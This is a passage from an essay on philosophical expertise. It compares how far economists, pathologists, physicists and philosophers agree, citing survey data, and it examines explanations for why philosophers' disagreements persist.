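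Economists who disagree about the size of an effect give an outsider more guidance than philosophers who disagree. Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1997), in *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?*, surveyed specialists in labour and public economics at 40 leading American universities. The median labour economist thought that raising the minimum wage by 10 percent would reduce teenage employment by 1 percent. An official who learns that some economists say zero and others say 2 percent can plan for a small effect, but there is no intermediate answer to plan for when philosophers disagree about whether there is a god.

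The specialists were nonetheless too sure of their numbers. Fuchs and colleagues asked each specialist for a range that was 95 percent likely to contain the true value, and for most questions many of the ranges excluded even the average estimate. A confident philosopher makes the same mistake if she ignores how many of her colleagues disagree.

The specialists were badly divided on policy. Only one of 13 proposals, a 25-cent increase in the petrol tax, had strong support or opposition. Their positions followed their values, such as how much they cared about equality compared with efficiency, more closely than their estimates of economic effects or their party. This fits Fuchs's earlier survey of health economists, who agreed about what makes people healthy but disagreed about health policy. However, Fuchs and colleagues concede that their questions about values could be seen as questions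 about general policy preferences. Someone who favours redistribution in general will naturally favour particular redistributive policies, so some of the correlation between values and policy positions is almost automatic.

Even so, an economist can reasonably say that some of these disputes lie outside economics. She may be an expert on how a higher minimum wage affects employment without being an expert on how many lost jobs would be justified by a pay rise for the workers who keep theirs. A moral philosopher can't set such disputes aside in this way, because how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain is part of her subject. The strong consensus among economists that incomes should be more equal isn't evidence of economic expertise either, since that question also lies outside economics.

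### Economists and the public

In *Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (2013), Sapienza and Zingales asked representative samples of about 1,000 American households simplified versions of 19 of the Chicago panel's questions. On average, the share of economists who agreed with a statement differed from the share of the public by 35 percentage points. Even Democrats who trusted markets, whose general outlook was closest to the economists', differed from them by an average of 30 points.

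The gap between economists and the public tended to be widest where economists agreed most. Of the panel, 92.5 percent thought a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel standards for cars, compared with 22.5 percent of the public. On school vouchers, where 43 percent of the panel was uncertain, the gap was only 5 points. The Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ on big policy questions* describes a comparison made a decade later, which found an average gap of 25 points across ten statements, though it sampled only 100 members of the public. Both groups wanted secure supplies of semiconductors, so wide agreement among economists does not always mean they disagree with the public.

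Telling people what economic experts thought changed few minds. When interviewers said that nearly all the experts preferred a carbon tax, support for it rose from 23 to 26 percent. When they said that the experts think stock prices are hard to predict, the share of people who agreed fell from 55 to 42 percent. Economists therefore agree on some questions, and outsiders could easily adopt their views but mostly don't.

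Sapienza and Zingales think the economists and the public were partly answering different questions. On the panel of economists, 92 percent agreed that the 2009 stimulus had lowered unemployment, but only 53 percent agreed that its benefits exceeded its costs. Among the public, nearly equal shares agreed with the two claims, 46 and 43 percent. Economists who favour a carbon tax tend to assume that the government will return the money fairly. When members of the public who preferred fuel standards were told that the government promised to offset the tax, only 17 percent changed their minds. About half of the rest said they didn't trust the government to keep the promise.

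The economists may well be right about the tax they had in mind, and the public may be right to doubt that it would get that tax. On this reading, economists have authority about what follows from certain assumptions, much as philosophers have authority about what a position implies. But economists have an advantage, because someone can later check whether the government returned the money.

### Economists and philosophers side by side

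The entropy index from the economists' survey also works for the PhilPapers results, if "other" takes the place of "agree with provisos".

| Proposition | For | Against | Provisos or other | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tariffs and quotas usually reduce welfare | 69.3% | 5.3% | 25.4% | 0.69 |
| Successful scientific theories are roughly true | 72.4% | 15.0% | 12.8% | 0.71 |
| Incomes in the US should be more equal | 65.2% | 14.2% | 20.6% | 0.80 |
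| There is no god | 66.9% | 18.9% | 14.0% | 0.78 |
| A minimum wage raises unemployment among the young and unskilled | 29.8% | 35.0% | 35.1% | 1.00 |
| The mind is entirely physical | 51.9% | 32.1% | 15.9% | 0.91 |

By the economists' standards, philosophers have a strong consensus that there is no god, and their answers about the mind are less spread out than economists' answers about the minimum wage. But the middle answers are not really equivalent, because an economist who agrees with provisos is mostly on the same side as one who simply agrees, while a philosopher who chooses "other" has usually rejected both sides.

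Whether agreement with provisos counts as agreement makes a large difference to the comparison with philosophers. Only four answers to the 39 main PhilPapers questions had more than 70 percent support. Six of the economists' 46 propositions reach that level if agreement with provisos is treated as a separate answer, which is about the same rate, and 25 do if it counts as agreement. Economists probably agree more than philosophers, but how much more depends on how serious the provisos were.

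The level of agreement a survey finds also depends on which propositions it includes. An essay on the perils of economic consensus, published by the World Economic Forum (2014), lists the top rate of income tax, the minimum wage and the effect of patents on innovation among the questions economists debate vigorously, and predicts that a survey of such questions would find little agreement. It adds that a consensus can arise for bad reasons as well as good ones. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez chose new propositions of current interest and found strong consensus on four of them, including that immigration benefits the American economy and that climate change threatens it. Bourget and Chalmers, by contrast, chose questions that philosophers had long discussed.

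Shared training could explain some of the economists' agreement, since most of them learn the same models from similar textbooks. Gordon and Dahl found that doctoral schools make no difference, which fits with the schools all teaching much the same thing. But shared training is not enough to produce agreement, because philosophers in the same tradition read many of the same papers and remain divided.

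Chalmers's claim was about big questions, and economists look much more like philosophers on those. The latest survey found no consensus at all on only one proposition, that changes in total demand affect output in the short run but not in the long run. The three answers drew 33, 32 and 35 percent of responses. Economists were also almost evenly divided over whether an economy in a slump eventually recovers on its own. These are among the central questions of macroeconomics. Chalmers concedes that the social sciences have also converged less than the hard sciences, so low convergence on big questions is not unique to philosophy.

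An outsider's reasons for trusting economists come mainly from smaller questions, where economists can find out that they were wrong. In spring 2025, many economists estimated how much the new American tariffs would raise prices. By October the effect looked slightly smaller than they had expected, partly because importers were paying an average rate of about 11 percent, while the official rate was about 20 percent.

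## How far doctors and physicists agree

Doctors, like economists, can sometimes find out that they were wrong, but doctors have a better way of doing it because they can assign patients to treatments at random and see which group does better. Physicists can often repeat a measurement until nobody doubts it. If people with these advantages still disagree about a good deal, disagreement alone is a poor reason to deny that someone is an expert.

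### Pathologists reading the same slides

About 1.6 million American women have a breast biopsy each year. To guide treatment, a pathologist examines the tissue under a microscope and classifies it as benign, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts), or invasive cancer.

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, tested how far pathologists agree when diagnosing breast biopsies. Three leading specialists separately read slides from 240 biopsies, then met to settle the cases on which they differed. Another 115 practising pathologists from eight US states each read 60 of the same slides without knowing anyone else's diagnosis. Their diagnoses matched the panel's in 75.3 percent of 6,900 readings.

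| Panel's diagnosis | Same diagnosis | More serious | Less serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 87% | 13% | n/a |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | n/a | 4% |

The overall figure understates how often pathologists would match the panel in ordinary work, because Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many hard cases. Atypia made up 30 percent of the test cases but only 4 to 10 percent of real biopsies. If a quarter of biopsies are invasive cancer, 7 percent are atypia and the rest are benign or DCIS, the same pathologists would match the panel about 85 percent of the time. Pathologists also normally see several slides per patient and can order further tests.

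But the disagreement over atypia is real, even among the specialists. Before they met, all three gave the same diagnosis in only 75 percent of cases. Abnormal tissue varies continuously from harmless to dangerous, and pathologists have to decide where to divide it into categories. Philosophers show a similar pattern when asked which beings are conscious. They mostly agree that people are and particles aren't, but in the 2020 survey 34.5 percent counted flies as conscious and 38.4 percent ruled them out.

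Pathologists who read more breast tissue agreed with the panel more often. Those who saw at least 20 cases a week matched it 80 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for those who saw fewer than five. Pathologists also had some sense of when they might be wrong. They matched the panel 79 percent of the time when they felt fairly confident and 60 percent of the time when they did not.

### Correcting for chance

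Raw percentages of agreement can mislead, because people who know nothing will agree some of the time. Suppose two doctors both look at the same 100 scans, each calls 90 of them healthy, and they agree on 84. If each had picked 90 scans at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, both saying "healthy" on about 81 (0.9 × 0.9) and "ill" on about one (0.1 × 0.1).

The usual correction for chance agreement is Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here kappa is (84 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.11. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

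The same calculation works for the biopsies. The panel called 30 percent of the slides benign and the pathologists called 38.5 percent benign, so by chance alone both would have said "benign" about 11.6 percent of the time. Adding the chance agreement in the other three categories brings the total to 28 percent. Kappa is therefore (75.3 − 28) / (100 − 28), or about 0.66. The pathologists did much better than guessing, even though they disagreed with the panel a quarter of the time.

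Agreement is lower when the distinctions are finer. *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ* describes nine breast pathologists from three countries who graded the condition as low, intermediate or high in 425 women. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.50. It was only 0.58 among pathologists who all used the British guidelines, so differences in guidelines explain little of the disagreement.

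### When doctors agreed and were wrong

These studies measure agreement. Elmore and colleagues caution that no evidence shows the panel's diagnoses predict what happens to patients better than the other pathologists' do. In principle, researchers could check by following the women for years, but a woman with DCIS usually has it removed, and then nobody can tell whether it would have become invasive.

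For treatments, doctors have a much better check, the randomised trial. A medical reversal occurs when such a trial finds that an established practice is no better than doing less or than what doctors did before. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) covers 3,017 trials published in leading journals between 2003 and 2017 and reports 396 reversals, or 13 percent. But more than a thousand of the trials tested new treatments, which cannot be reversed. Of the 1,644 that tested an established practice, 24 percent ended in a reversal.

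In one case, national guidelines recommended thigh-length compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the leg after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10 percent of those who wore the stockings developed clots, compared with 10.5 percent of those who did not. The stockings also caused harm, with adverse events in 5 percent of wearers and 1 percent of the others.

These results don't show that a quarter of medicine doesn't work, because researchers are more likely to run trials of practices they already doubt. Herrera-Perez and colleagues also counted a practice as established if it appeared in guidelines or if doctors used it outside trials, even if few did, so some reversals overturned a habit rather than a consensus. Systematic reviews confirmed 53 percent of the reversals, were inconclusive about 28 percent and hadn't been done for the rest. The share of reversals also varies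 by field. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* lists 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices in cancer journals from 2009 to 2018, or 13 percent.

Some of the reversals are doubtful, such as the one against regular mammograms for women in their forties. The trial behind that reversal found 17 percent fewer deaths from breast cancer among the women invited for screening, with a margin of error from 34 percent fewer to 4 percent more. This is weak evidence of a benefit, and hardly evidence that there is none. In 2024 the main American advisory panel on screening recommended mammograms from the age of 40.

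Even with these allowances, doctors who followed guidelines were sometimes wrong together, and they learned it only because somebody counted blood clots or deaths, which did not depend on what doctors believed about the treatment. Philosophers have no equivalent check. If 90 percent of them came to accept compatibilism and it was false, they could discover the mistake only through more philosophical argument, which is the method the sceptic distrusts. The comparison with medicine therefore supports the sceptic as much as the philosopher, because it shows that experts can disagree about hard cases but also that a profession's agreement is not enough to establish expertise.

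### What physicists think quantum mechanics means

Quantum mechanics describes an unmeasured particle by a wavefunction, which assigns probabilities to the results of possible measurements. An electron's wavefunction can be spread over many places, but anyone who measures its position finds it in one place. Physicists agree on how to calculate the probabilities, and the calculations are accurate enough to use in designing computer chips. They disagree about what happens during a measurement.

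In the Copenhagen interpretation, which most textbooks follow, measurement collapses the wavefunction to a single result, and the theory gives little description of the particle before that. Spontaneous-collapse theories change the equations so that wavefunctions collapse by themselves. In pilot-wave theory, the best-known hidden-variables theory, the particle always has a definite position and the wavefunction guides it. In the many-worlds interpretation, the wavefunction never collapses, and every possible result happens in its own branch of reality. In epistemic views, the wavefunction only represents what somebody knows or expects.

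In 2025 *Nature* emailed more than 15,000 researchers who had published on quantum mechanics and received more than 1,100 replies. *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say About Reality?* (Gibney 2025) reports the results. They are shown here beside those of a larger open poll by the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine*, analysed in *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues 2026), and the answers philosophers gave in 2020.

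| Interpretation | *Nature*, 2025 | *Physics Magazine*, 2025 | Philosophers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | 35.7% | not offered |
| Epistemic | 17% | 9.2% (QBism only) | 12.8% |
| Many worlds | 15% | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Pilot wave or hidden variables | 7% | 5.8% | 21.9% |
| Collapse | 4% | 6.5% | 17.1% |

Physicists look somewhat more united than philosophers, mainly because they could choose Copenhagen in their survey. Philosophers who favour that view had to pick "collapse", "epistemic" or "other", and 32 percent of the philosophers surveyed chose "other". Physicists who chose Copenhagen in the *Nature* survey also disagreed about the wavefunction, with 29 percent saying that it represents something real and 63 percent that it is only information about probabilities. Nearly half the experimental physicists favoured Copenhagen, compared with a third of the theorists and only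 20 percent of people who had done research in philosophy or on the foundations of quantum theory.

Physicists also hold these views more tentatively than the percentages suggest. Only 24 percent of the respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct, while the others considered it adequate or useful for some purposes. *Surveying the Attitudes of Physicists Concerning Foundational Issues of Quantum Mechanics* (Sivasundaram and Nielsen 2016) reports replies from 149 of the 1,234 physicists contacted. Most of the 149 thought interpretation important, but only a minority were familiar with the basic issues. Philosophers were in a similar position in 2020, when roughly half of those who saw the question skipped it or said they did not know enough to answer.

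Physicists show no sign of converging on an interpretation of quantum mechanics. *Has Anything Changed?* (2025) reports that 27 percent favored Copenhagen in a poll of 48 people at a 1997 workshop. Its share was 39 percent in Sivasundaram and Nielsen's survey, 28 percent at a 2024 conference according to the *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (2025), and 36 percent in the 2025 *Nature* survey. *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics* (2025) cites a poll of 30 people that put it at 60 percent. These samples are too small and too different to show a trend. Younger physicists do not seem to be settling on an answer either, since CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) found similarly diverse views at every career stage in the *Nature* data.

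### Philosophical questions or frontier questions

Physicists may disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics because the question is philosophical. If so, philosophical questions, or the methods people use on them, cause disagreement no matter who works on them. Another explanation is that every field is divided at its frontier, and the interpretation of quantum mechanics is part of the frontier of physics.

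Respondents to the *Physics Magazine* poll were at least as divided on some plainly empirical questions as on quantum mechanics. Asked about dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, 25.9 percent thought that its density changes over time and 24.0 percent thought that it is constant. Asked what explains the unexpectedly fast rotation of galaxies, which is usually attributed to unseen dark matter, no more than 21 percent chose any one answer. String theory was the most popular candidate for a theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics, but only 18.9 percent chose it, and 28.7 percent had no opinion.

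Any reader of the magazine could answer the poll, so some of the division may come from people answering outside their specialism. But a poll of 85 scientists at the 2024 conference found no majority view on dark energy either, with 38 percent favouring a constant density and 16 percent a varying one.

Opinion at the frontier may also have shifted between those two polls. In that time DESI, a project that maps the positions of millions of galaxies, published results suggesting that dark energy may be weakening. Afshordi and colleagues think this may have contributed to the change in responses, though the difference in samples could explain it equally well. Even so, physicists on both sides know what sort of observation would change their minds, and telescopes are collecting the data.

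Physicists have settled disputes like this before, including one that had seemed philosophical. Around 1900 Ernst Mach and Wilhelm Ostwald doubted that atoms were real, since nobody could observe one, and regarded them as a convenient way of organising results. In 1905 Einstein calculated how far a tiny grain floating in water should drift if molecules were constantly hitting it. A few years later Jean Perrin measured the drift and used it to calculate the number of molecules in a given quantity of a substance. Quite different methods gave nearly the same number, which would be a remarkable coincidence if molecules did not exist. Ostwald changed his mind, and within a few years almost every physicist accepted atoms.

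Part of the dispute over quantum mechanics has gone the same way. Einstein thought that particles must have definite properties before anyone measures them. In the 1960s John Bell showed that if they do, and if nothing done to one particle can instantly affect another far away, there is a limit to how closely measurements on a pair of particles can match. In experiments they match more closely than that, so the two assumptions, both of which Einstein held, cannot both be true. Alain Aspect and Anton Zeilinger shared a Nobel prize in 2022 for such experiments. At a meeting in 2025 Zeilinger said "There is no quantum world", and Aspect said he disagreed.

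The remaining dispute is hard to settle because the surviving interpretations mostly predict the same results. Spontaneous collapse is an exception because it changes the equations, but Gibney notes that no experiment has detected the change so far. According to Scientific American, 58 percent of the respondents expected experiments to help decide between the interpretations. They may be right, but most of the competing interpretations have been around for at least 68 years.

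The explanation that fits best combines parts of the other two. People in any field disagree when the evidence does not strongly favour one answer, and the disagreement lasts until they can get better evidence. A question feels philosophical partly because nobody has found a way to test the answers. Russell gave a similar explanation of why the sciences separated from philosophy. This also explains why physicists and philosophers give similar answers to the same question. When asked why the constants of physics permit life, 26 percent of physicists and 32 percent of philosophers called it a brute fact, the most popular answer in both groups.

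In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers considers the objection that physicists disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics. He replies that if the sciences fail to converge only on their philosophical questions, this supports his contrast between science and philosophy. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but dark matter is a problem for the simple version of the contrast, because physicists disagree about what it is and that question is not philosophical. Chalmers grants that scientists disagree about some non-philosophical questions, such as how life began, and claims only that they have converged on many others.

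Van Inwagen overstated his case when he claimed that philosophy is nearly all cutting edge, since philosophers agree about many conditional and negative results. But his claim is closer to the truth about big questions. Physicists don't know what dark energy is, but they can say what stars are made of and why they shine, which were big questions in 1850. Philosophers have very few such answers to their own big questions of 1850.

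### Where scientists nearly all agree

Climate scientists agree much more closely. In 2009 Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman published a survey of 3,146 earth scientists, which asked whether human activity is a significant factor in changing the average global temperature. Overall, 82 percent said yes. Among the 77 who specialised in climate and mostly published on it, 75 (97 percent) said yes. That group is small, and the question's wording is mild, because a "significant" factor could account for less than half of the warming. Larger studies have since found similar or higher figures.

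Scientists reached this agreement within a few decades. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, thought it would take a decade or more to detect the effect of greenhouse gases unequivocally. In 2021 it called human influence on the climate unequivocal.

To put these questions on one scale, take two people at random from those who chose one of the answers on offer, and ask how likely they are to have chosen the same one. Then correct for chance as kappa does, where chance means that everybody picks among the answers at random. (Chalmers suggests a more elaborate measure of the same kind, Krippendorff's alpha.)

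| Question | Who answered | Answers | Two people agree | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are humans changing the climate? | Climate specialists | 2 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Is there a god? | Philosophers | 2 | 66% | 0.31 |
| What does quantum mechanics mean? | Physicists | 6 | 29% | 0.15 |
| Is the mind entirely physical? | Philosophers | 2 | 53% | 0.06 |
| Why is the universe's expansion speeding up? | Physicists | 4 | 28% | 0.03 |
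| What explains the rotation of galaxies? | Physicists | 6 | 19% | 0.03 |
| What does quantum mechanics mean? | Philosophers | 4 | 26% | 0.01 |
| What makes acts right? | Philosophers | 3 | 34% | 0.01 |

The figures for physicists come from the *Physics Magazine* poll and depend on how the pollsters divided up the answers, so small differences mean nothing. Physicists choosing between explanations of galaxy rotation and philosophers choosing between theories of right action both agree barely more than people choosing at random. A reader could not tell from the last column which of the two groups belongs to a successful science.

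How agreement changes as people learn more is a better clue. Climate specialists agree more than other earth scientists, and pathologists who read more slides agree with the panel more often. On quantum mechanics, the people who have studied the question most are the least likely to accept the most common answer, and they do not seem to have settled on another. Zeilinger and two colleagues polled 33 leading thinkers on the subject at a conference in 2011, and MIT Technology Review's *Poll Reveals Quantum Physicists’ Disagreement About the Nature of Reality* (2013) describes their opinions as wildly different. Philosophical specialists are a mixed case, since they agree more than other philosophers on Newcomb's problem but are generally less willing to accept the standard options.

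### What disagreement says about reliability

In medicine, people rightly infer unreliability from disagreement. Pathologists matched the panel on only 48 percent of atypia cases, so a woman with that diagnosis should not rely on one reading, and Elmore and colleagues suggest she get a second opinion. But people don't infer from this that pathologists cannot recognise invasive cancer. The inference holds only for the kind of question on which people disagree.

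The same rule implies that an individual physicist's opinion about dark energy is not a reliable guide to the truth. That seems correct, and most physicists would probably agree. Their unreliability on this question does not show that their methods are bad, because those methods have not yet produced an answer. A physicist who favours a varying dark energy is making an educated guess before the evidence has settled the question.

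A philosopher could likewise call compatibilism her best guess while the arguments are incomplete. But physicists' methods have settled other questions as hard as dark energy, and physicists can say which observations would settle this one. Philosophers can make similar claims about very few big questions. Step 4 of the sceptic's argument therefore needs a premise besides disagreement: that philosophers have no independent check on their answers and hardly any record of passing one. This premise makes the argument much stronger, but also means that it mostly doesn't apply to economists, doctors and physicists.

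The premise that philosophy lacks a check on its answers also limits what the sceptic can conclude. It does not apply to questions about whether a conclusion follows from its premises, because anyone can check the steps. And if the missing check is what matters, much of the sceptic's original complaint would remain even if philosophers agreed on a big question. Doctors, for example, agreed about compression stockings until a trial of 2,500 patients showed that they were wrong.

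## Why philosophers fail to converge

Sceptics say philosophers disagree because their methods do not work. Other explanations also fit the disagreement, so by itself it does little to support the sceptics. Suppose that lasting disagreement would be 95 percent likely if philosophers reasoned badly, and 90 percent likely if they reasoned well about questions that nobody can yet settle. Someone who starts out thinking the two explanations equally likely should end up only about 51 percent confident that philosophers reason badly. To learn more, she needs evidence about why they disagree.

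Most of the rival explanations still imply that many philosophers are wrong about the disputed questions. But they have different implications for how reliable philosophers are on other questions and whether philosophers do better than laypeople.

### The zombie argument, round by round

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers argues that philosophers, unlike mathematicians and experimental scientists, can rarely get from premises that everyone in their field accepts to strong and surprising conclusions. Opponents can almost always find a premise that is easy to reject. Chalmers calls this premise deniability, and his own argument against physicalism is a good example.

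In the 1990s Chalmers argued from zombies, the imagined creatures that are physically identical to us but not conscious, roughly as follows:

1. Zombies are conceivable, meaning that the idea of one contains no contradiction.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, and physicalism is false.

Some physicalists, such as Daniel Dennett, reject the first premise. A zombie would complain of pain, remember it and try to avoid it. Dennett thought that anyone who imagined all this in full detail would have imagined a conscious person. The drawback of this reply is that it commits them to saying that once we have explained everything a brain does, nothing about experience is left to explain.

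Other physicalists reject the second premise. They borrow Kripke's point that water could not have been anything but H₂O, even if people can seem to imagine otherwise, and argue that zombies might be impossible in the same way.

Chalmers replied, following Kripke, that the two cases differ. Someone who thinks she is imagining water without H₂O is really imagining another liquid that looks and tastes like water, and such a liquid is possible. This explanation doesn't work for zombies, because any state that feels like pain is pain, whereas a liquid can seem like water without being water.

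Brian Loar and other physicalists then refined their view. They proposed that we think about our own experiences with special concepts, which we use partly by having or recalling the experiences themselves. On their view, these concepts have no logical connection to the concepts of brain science, so zombies would seem conceivable to us even if experiences were brain processes.

Chalmers answered with a dilemma. If we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves who lack these special concepts, then the physical facts explain the concepts no better than they explain consciousness. If we cannot, then zombies must have the concepts too. But zombies do not know what experience is like, so the concepts cannot explain how we know it. Katalin Balog replied that this dilemma gives physicalists no new reason to abandon their proposal, and concluded that the arguments do not rationally compel either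 side to give up its view.

Chalmers also had to refine his conclusion. Physicists describe what matter does, but perhaps not what it is in itself. If consciousness depends on that hidden nature, a creature that matched us only in what physicists describe would not be a complete duplicate. He now concludes that either physicalism is false or consciousness depends on the hidden nature of matter.

In the 2020 survey, 16.4 percent of philosophers said that zombies are inconceivable, 36.5 percent that they are conceivable but impossible, and 24.4 percent that they are possible. The 2009 figures were 16, 36 and 23 percent. The two surveys are not strictly comparable, but they show no sign that philosophers were converging on one view.

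Chalmers calls this result "sophisticated disagreement". Each side gives up cruder versions of its view, as utilitarians did, and the dispute goes on. Scientists can also protect a theory by revising it, but usually not indefinitely. Smith gives the example of phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials released. Its defenders repeatedly revised the theory to accommodate Lavoisier's experiments, but by the early 1800s they could no longer sustain it.

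A premise can be true, and even obvious to an ideal reasoner, while real philosophers deny it, so premise deniability does not show that the zombie argument is bad. But it does mean that a philosopher who starts with a false view will probably never meet an argument that forces her to give it up. Premise deniability also leaves open the deeper question of why philosophers run out of premises that everyone accepts, and Chalmers admits that it is close to a restatement of the problem. The fact that settled questions move to the sciences does not answer that question either.

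### Missing facts and ambiguous words

Some philosophical questions may have no true answer. If no moral theory is objectively correct, ethicists have no truth to converge on. Chalmers has some sympathy with this view of ethics. If it is right, ethicists and laypeople who defend their moral theories as objectively true are all mistaken, however well they argue.

That philosophical questions have no answers cannot be the general explanation, because whether there are objective moral facts is a question with an answer, and philosophers disagree about that too. Evidence for this explanation is also hard to find, because people would disagree indefinitely whether a question had no answer or had one that was out of reach.

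Philosophers may also fail to converge because they use the same word in different senses. Each side could then be right in its own sense, and philosophers would be more accurate than the survey splits suggest. Chalmers has proposed testing for this by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Without the phrase "free will", compatibilists and incompatibilists still disagree about whether anyone could deserve punishment if determinism is true.

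Newcomb's problem is harder to explain as a verbal dispute, since philosophers are still divided over whether to take one box or two, and the choice involves no obviously ambiguous word. Researchers could test the verbal explanation more widely by defining the key terms for half the respondents to a survey. If those respondents agreed much more than the others, many philosophical disputes would be less serious than they look.

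### Distance from data and the limits of human minds

Philosophical claims are often far from anything people can observe. This would make philosophers unreliable about free will for the same reason that physicists are unreliable about dark energy, without reflecting badly on their skill. Chalmers's exceptions to low convergence give this explanation some support. He finds that scientific results have most affected views about concrete reality, as evolution has affected theism, and that formal results have most affected formal questions, as Gödel's theorems have in the philosophy of mathematics. Neither kind of result often produces agreement in ethics.

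Distance from data cannot be enough to prevent convergence. Physicists have come to agree about very small things and the distant past, and mathematicians agree without making observations. One could say that mathematicians' axioms are their data, but Chalmers replies that we would then need to know why philosophers have no equally good data.

Colin McGinn thinks philosophers fail to converge because humans did not evolve to do philosophy. Understanding how the mind relates to the body would not have helped our ancestors have more children, so natural selection did not favour the ability to understand it. But as Chalmers points out, abstract mathematics would not have helped them either, and humans can do it.

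Van Inwagen reaches a similar conclusion. He supposes that some level of intelligence is enough to answer the big questions. Philosophers' record makes it unlikely that humans are far above that level, and it would be a coincidence if we were only just at it, so we are probably below it. Chalmers doubts that being just at that level would be such a coincidence, because we answer a vast range of scientific questions that we seem only just clever enough to answer.

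If van Inwagen is right, nobody has absolute expertise on the big questions, and no human will acquire it without becoming more intelligent. Philosophers could still be right more often than laypeople, who have the same limits. If philosophers were only slightly less intelligent than the questions require, we would expect the cleverest to agree more than the rest. Chalmers's impression is that they disagree about as much as the rest. If he is right, either the required intelligence is far above ours or intelligence is not the obstacle. He suggests that enhanced humans, or artificial beings more intelligent than us, might one day answer the questions, which would test van Inwagen's explanation directly.

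### Careers and training

Philosophers have professional reasons to disagree. Smith notes that they can publish only original contributions, so they can't build a career on agreeing with a famous colleague. If this affects what philosophers write but not what they believe, it doesn't make them less reliable, and anonymous surveys should find much more agreement than the journals suggest. Philosophers did agree more in these surveys than they had predicted, but they were still far from a consensus, so incentives to publish explain only part of the disagreement.

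Disagreement would be more damaging to claims of expertise if it came from training. Smith cites G. A. Cohen, who observed that most people of his generation who studied at Oxford believed in the analytic–synthetic distinction, between statements that are true because of what their words mean and those that are true because of how the world is. Most of those who studied at Harvard, where W. V. Quine had argued against the distinction, did not. Students at both universities could read the same papers. If the choice of university decided what they believed, at least one group was wrong for reasons unrelated to whether the distinction holds.

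Cohen's observation is only an anecdote. Someone could check it by testing whether philosophers with doctorates from the same university agree more than other pairs do. Gordon and Dahl ran this test on economists and found that those from the same university did not agree more. Chalmers accepts that social factors affect which views are popular, but scientists also have careers and influential teachers. He doubts that such factors alone explain why biologists completed the human genome project and philosophers have not solved the mind–body problem.

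### Biased reading of evidence

In a 1979 study of myside bias, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 Stanford students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read two invented studies, one indicating that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the pro-deterrence study 3.2 points more convincing than the other, while opponents rated it 2.2 points less convincing. After reading both studies, supporters said they had become more favourable to the death penalty, and opponents said they had become more hostile to it.

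Later researchers confirmed that people rate evidence more highly when it supports their views, but mostly failed to confirm that mixed evidence pushes opposing views further apart. Lord and his colleagues had relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed, and had no control group. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock repeated the experiment with 686 people, randomly assigning them to read different combinations of studies. According to the corrected figures in *Errata*, a note on their paper, reading two pro-deterrence studies instead of two anti-deterrence ones raised support for the death penalty by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale among supporters and 0.23 among opponents, though the estimates for opponents were not statistically significant. An earlier study, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had also concluded that polarisation is real but infrequent.

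Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tested whether people become more extreme when they read arguments against their position on the issues they care about most. They asked participants to name those issues and used the language model GPT-3 to write the arguments. Participants became more extreme only when the arguments were vitriolic. Calmer arguments had no measurable effect or made people slightly more moderate. Philosophical journals rarely print vitriol, so reading opponents' papers probably does not make philosophers more extreme.

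This evidence counts against Smith's claim that people with strong opinions tend to come out of an inquiry more confident than they went in. Such an increase in confidence seems to be uncommon. But philosophers can fail to converge without moving apart, as long as each finds the arguments on her own side a little better.

In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Kari Edwards and Edward Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments against their beliefs, try harder to refute them and judge them weaker. Chalmers describes philosophers doing something similar when they reject an argument's conclusion first and then work out which premise they must deny. Extra scrutiny is sometimes reasonable, since anyone shown a proof that 1 = 2 should look for the mistake. It becomes a problem when the original belief is false and no later evidence can reveal the error.

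In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed the research on myside bias and found that the size of the bias has very little relation to intelligence. Most participants were university students, whose abilities vary less than those of the whole population, which could weaken the correlations, but several of them were zero.

Dan Kahan and his colleagues made the stronger claim in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that ability makes the bias worse. They presented the same figures as results of either a skin-rash treatment or a gun ban. People who were good with numbers interpreted the skin-rash results better than others, but were more divided along political lines over the gun ban. Other researchers have struggled to reproduce this. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* reports biased reasoning in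 general but no extra bias among the numerate. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, found no link in a large American sample. Philosophers' ability therefore gives us no reason to think they are more or less biased than other people.

### Philosophers' judgments about cases

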